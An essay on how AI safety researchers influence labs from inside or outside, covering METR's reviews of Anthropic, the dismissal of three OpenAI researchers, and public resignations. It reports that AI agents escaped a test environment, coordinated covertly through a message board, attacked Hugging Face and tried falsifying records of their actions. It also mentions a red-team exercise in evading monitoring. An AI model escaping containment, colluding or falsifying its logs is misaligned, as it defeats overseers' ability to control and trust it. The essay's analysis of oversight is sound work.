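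Leike's move also offers limited reassurance about a downturn. He found a suitable job within two weeks because Anthropic was competing with OpenAI, had money and already employed people in his field. If both companies had stopped hiring, he could probably still have found a university post, but with much less computing power. His less famous colleagues might have had to leave safety research. Having several employers protects the field less when the same people keep moving between them. Anthropic hired researchers after both of OpenAI's largest break-ups, so large cuts at Anthropic would now affect many of the same people.

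Most of the people who left OpenAI chose to go. Several cared enough about safety to give up a good job, and Kokotajlo said he also gave up a large sum of money. That commitment probably helps explain why so many of them stayed in the field. Layoffs would also include people who were less committed or could not afford to wait for another safety job, so a smaller share of those laid off would probably remain in safety research.

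FHI's hiring freeze may be the best guide to how a downturn would begin. A lab or nonprofit worried about money would probably stop hiring before it dismissed anyone, and at first its research might look unaffected. But as temporary contracts ended, it would lose its younger researchers, and the senior ones would have to take on more of the administration. FHI's donors could not prevent these losses because the university would not let it use their money. In a downturn the obstacle would be a lack of money, so a donor who still had some could help a great deal by stepping in early. A donor who waited for an organisation to announce its closure could be acting three years after most of the team had left.

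Reassignment would be harder still to notice. If a lab dismisses its safety team, newspapers will probably cover it, and the former staff can explain what happened. If the lab moves the team's members into product teams instead, they may continue their research for a while before all their new assignments become product work. Even at OpenAI, which had ample money, a spokesperson could not tell a reporter where the seven members of the Mission Alignment team had gone.

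## Can safety researchers influence AI from outside the leading labs?

Outsiders have had some influence on AI companies in 2026, mainly over what they disclose and whom they allow to inspect their records. There is much less evidence that outsiders have changed how a lab trains a model or when it releases one. Outsiders rely on allies inside the labs, who supply the data and explain what it means. If a lab cut its safety staff in a downturn, outside researchers would probably lose influence too, unless governments made the lab open its records.

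### What researchers gain by staying or leaving

Researchers inside a lab can study a model months before the public sees it. Anthropic had its first models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, according to a reply by Dario Amodei in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In the meantime, a limited group of partners used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, while Anthropic worked on safeguards against hacking. Most outsiders, however skilled, could not have tested the models during those four months.

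Amodei offers the delay as an example of a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development is possible, which raises the standard for its rivals. He thinks this works far better when the company has one of the best models. Events in 2026 give his view some support. The clearest decisions to hold back a model that year were Anthropic's delay of Mythos and OpenAI's slowdown in August, and as far as anyone has disclosed, both came from inside the companies.

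But Amodei runs his company, so his influence is little guide to how much an ordinary safety researcher has. Jan Leike led a team at OpenAI and still could not get the computing power the company had publicly promised him. David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework for catastrophic risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years, convinced that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, according to Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. As far as he knew, he had never had a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, and he could not change that even though he had a hand in every major safety report.

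People who leave can speak more freely, although they may lose money by doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up shares in OpenAI so that he could criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Others speak out without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with a researcher who quit the company in September 2026 and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

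Outsiders can also work with several competing companies, which an employee of one of them could hardly do. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. As part of the study, a tester spent three weeks at Anthropic pretending to be an evil version of Claude and looking for ways to escape notice, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

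Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. The best outside researchers may often be people who first learned how a lab works by working in one. If nobody concerned about safety ever took a job at a lab, there would eventually be no new outside researchers with that experience.

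### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, having planned to spend two. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some had also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions.

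The return visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied an overlapping set of nearly 1,200, chosen only because the agents had used the main message board. The investigators then tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Without the second set, they would have had to judge the incident from a sample that OpenAI had picked for another purpose.

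The investigators still could not check many things. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and a period that OpenAI defined. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, it excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

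The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and then checked what they could. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too charitably. The investigators did not catch any of the agents lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

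OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR also disclosed that its staff knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation would face the same pressure, and most would probably not disclose it.

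OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside investigation informed its own analysis of what had happened. It is unclear whether the investigation also affected the company's remedies, because the investigators had no mandate to examine them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

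### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR reviewed two sections of the report, with very different levels of access for each, and has since placed staff inside the company.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk, 20 October | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any of it |
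| Review of risk from automated research, 5 November | The internal report and extensive private data | Could redact non-public information |
| Embedded team of six, from 15 October | Almost as much as Anthropic's own risk team | No veto over METR's risk analysis |

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had much less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. But they had to rely on the company's own account, which they could not check against the underlying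 records. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

With more data, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish responded by promising a report on how the company measured up to its own safety policy, along with new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat. If Anthropic accepts METR's reading in that report and the new measures follow from it, outsiders will have had an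 important influence on safety at the company.

METR's earlier reviews mostly changed documents. In March it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its users' work. Anthropic had sent a first version dated 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and METR (2026) expected the public version to resemble the revision. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that another Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR again expected changes to the public version (METR, 2026). These revisions are useful, because a company that has to justify its claims may discover that it can't. But none of the reviews seems to have delayed a model, and by October METR was still finding serious gaps in Anthropic's reasoning.

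The embedded team could do better. Its members have company equipment and a place to work, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Amodei compared such teams to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access but rejected the comparison. He said large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of practice, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork.

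Gyges (2026) is harsher in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to the labs and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The last objection is the most serious. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. But Gyges goes too far in rejecting the arrangement altogether, because six well-informed people who can publish a warning without permission could cause Anthropic real trouble with politicians and its shareholders.

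### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on AI safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also helped to investigate the attack, and was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development until safety could catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had called for such a slowdown in an open letter in July, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

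Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job," in a post that the Indian Express (2026) reproduced. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter the three published, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed and had the support of some board members and executives.

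OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had opened an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked its IT staff to. She said she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately, according to the Financial Express.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. In a public statement, the company described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said it had supported the researchers' work, valued their willingness to challenge ideas and was sad to lose them. It gave few details because it generally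 keeps employment matters private.

The public evidence isn't enough to settle this dispute. OpenAI may have serious evidence about former employees that it cannot fairly publish, but it would also have reason to keep the details vague if its case were weak. METR, which might know something about Korbak's part in the dispute, declined to comment.

Whoever is right, the episode shows how much outside oversight can depend on a few employees. An investigator needs someone who knows which records exist and which colleague can explain them. Korbak's replacement would have to learn this and, after three dismissals, might hesitate to answer questions by phone. In a downturn, a lab could also lay off an investigator's contact without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Employees who feared for their jobs would also have more reason to keep quiet.

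The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to let its researchers talk openly with outsiders. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed". In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi points out that OpenAI would express support for these requests whether or not it meant to carry them out. He suggests that a better early test is whether OpenAI meets another of the letter's requests, for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would protect researchers who followed them, but also make it easier for OpenAI to justify dismissing those who didn't.

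The researchers got an answer, but it mostly repeated commitments OpenAI had already made. On 12 September, Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators more access, and on 9 October the company was still finalising the contracts.

### Do public resignations change anything?

In February 2026 two researchers resigned publicly within about a week. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in The New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT could push the company to manipulate users who had confided in the chatbot about their health and relationships. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He said it was hard to ensure that an organisation's values really governed its actions.

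Both resignations got plenty of attention. Scripps News reported no change at either company, though its report came only days later and OpenAI did not respond to its questions. Nobody seems to have traced a later decision to either resignation. The effect of Hitzig's would be easier to assess, since she objected to a particular plan that OpenAI could have dropped or changed. Sharma's concerns were so broad that almost any later safety measure, or none, could be presented as a response.

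Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September looks more influential. His warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" drew more than 125 million views on X, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI development and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. Altman made his own promise the same day. Zvi calls Coxon the tipping point in a broader shift of opinion among people at the labs.

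Coxon may have affected the timing more than the decision. The Hugging Face attack, the open letter from lab employees and METR's investigation had come first, and any of them could have persuaded Amodei. Coxon also had no unusual knowledge of Anthropic's safety work. He trained models, had been at the company for four months and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. But he left before any of his shares vested, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. Sharma knew far more about Anthropic's safeguards but spoke in February, before the summer's incidents had given people a reason to listen.

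Protest resignations may also become less persuasive as they become common. Robinson called his own "something of a cliché". A downturn would make such resignations harder to interpret, because the public might suspect that the researcher was about to lose the job anyway. Someone laid off in a general cut would have a less compelling story, even with the same knowledge.

### What a downturn would do to outside access

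A lab would save little money by shutting outsiders out. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face investigation. At its latest annualised revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI takes in that much in about four minutes. The work also took time from at least nine OpenAI researchers during a busy period, and that time might be harder to spare after layoffs.

Fear of bad publicity would probably matter more. A lab trying to raise money during a crash would not want investors to read that its agents had escaped again, or that its safety report was inadequate. It might keep a contract with outside evaluators but narrow the next investigation, and few people would notice.

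Evaluators would have trouble replacing the support they lost from AI companies. METR uses access and computing credits from these companies in its research and engineering (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). A donor could pay for the credits but not for access to private transcripts.

Layoffs would help METR with hiring. Barnes has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard. Former lab staff could fill some of the gaps. They would be most valuable in their first year or so, while their knowledge of the labs' methods was still current.

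Governments might also be able to demand access that a prosperous lab would refuse. A company in financial trouble may want public contracts, a loan or help with its electricity supply, and a government could offer these only if inspectors could see its safety records. This is a more modest version of Remmelt's hope for a political opening, and it doesn't require the industry to collapse. But a government worried about losing its leading AI companies could easily relax the rules to keep them in business, and the Trump administration has so far encouraged companies to police themselves on safety.

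### Why governments need people outside the labs

AI companies already have considerable influence over the laws that would govern them. Amodei says Anthropic played "a key role" in SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In 2026 Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, says the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

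Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length to Calvin, a critic outside the company, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He defended most of the company's record and noted that he had argued publicly in June for giving the government power to block releases. Most critics do not get such a serious answer. But the reply does not settle which version of the bill would work. Legislators need advisers to help them judge that, people who understand how labs operate and whose salaries do not depend on one.

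The need would grow if Congress required companies to report serious incidents, one of the modest measures that Wiblin thinks has a chance, because somebody would have to judge those reports. Three experienced investigators needed six days on site, weeks of further work and a great deal of AI assistance to produce partial answers about one week at OpenAI. A government office that received even a fraction of METR's 44 cases in a year would need a much larger staff, and former lab researchers would be obvious candidates.

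Safety researchers outside the labs could help Congress before it passes any law. Its committees, which Democrats will control from January 2027, can subpoena documents and witnesses, and the president cannot veto a hearing. METR could see only what OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to show it. A committee could demand records that a company would rather keep private, though the company might contest the demand in court. Committee staff would need to know what to ask for. A researcher who had recently left a lab could, as far as a confidentiality agreement allowed, tell them that monitoring logs exist, who reviews them and which safety tests the company runs before a release.
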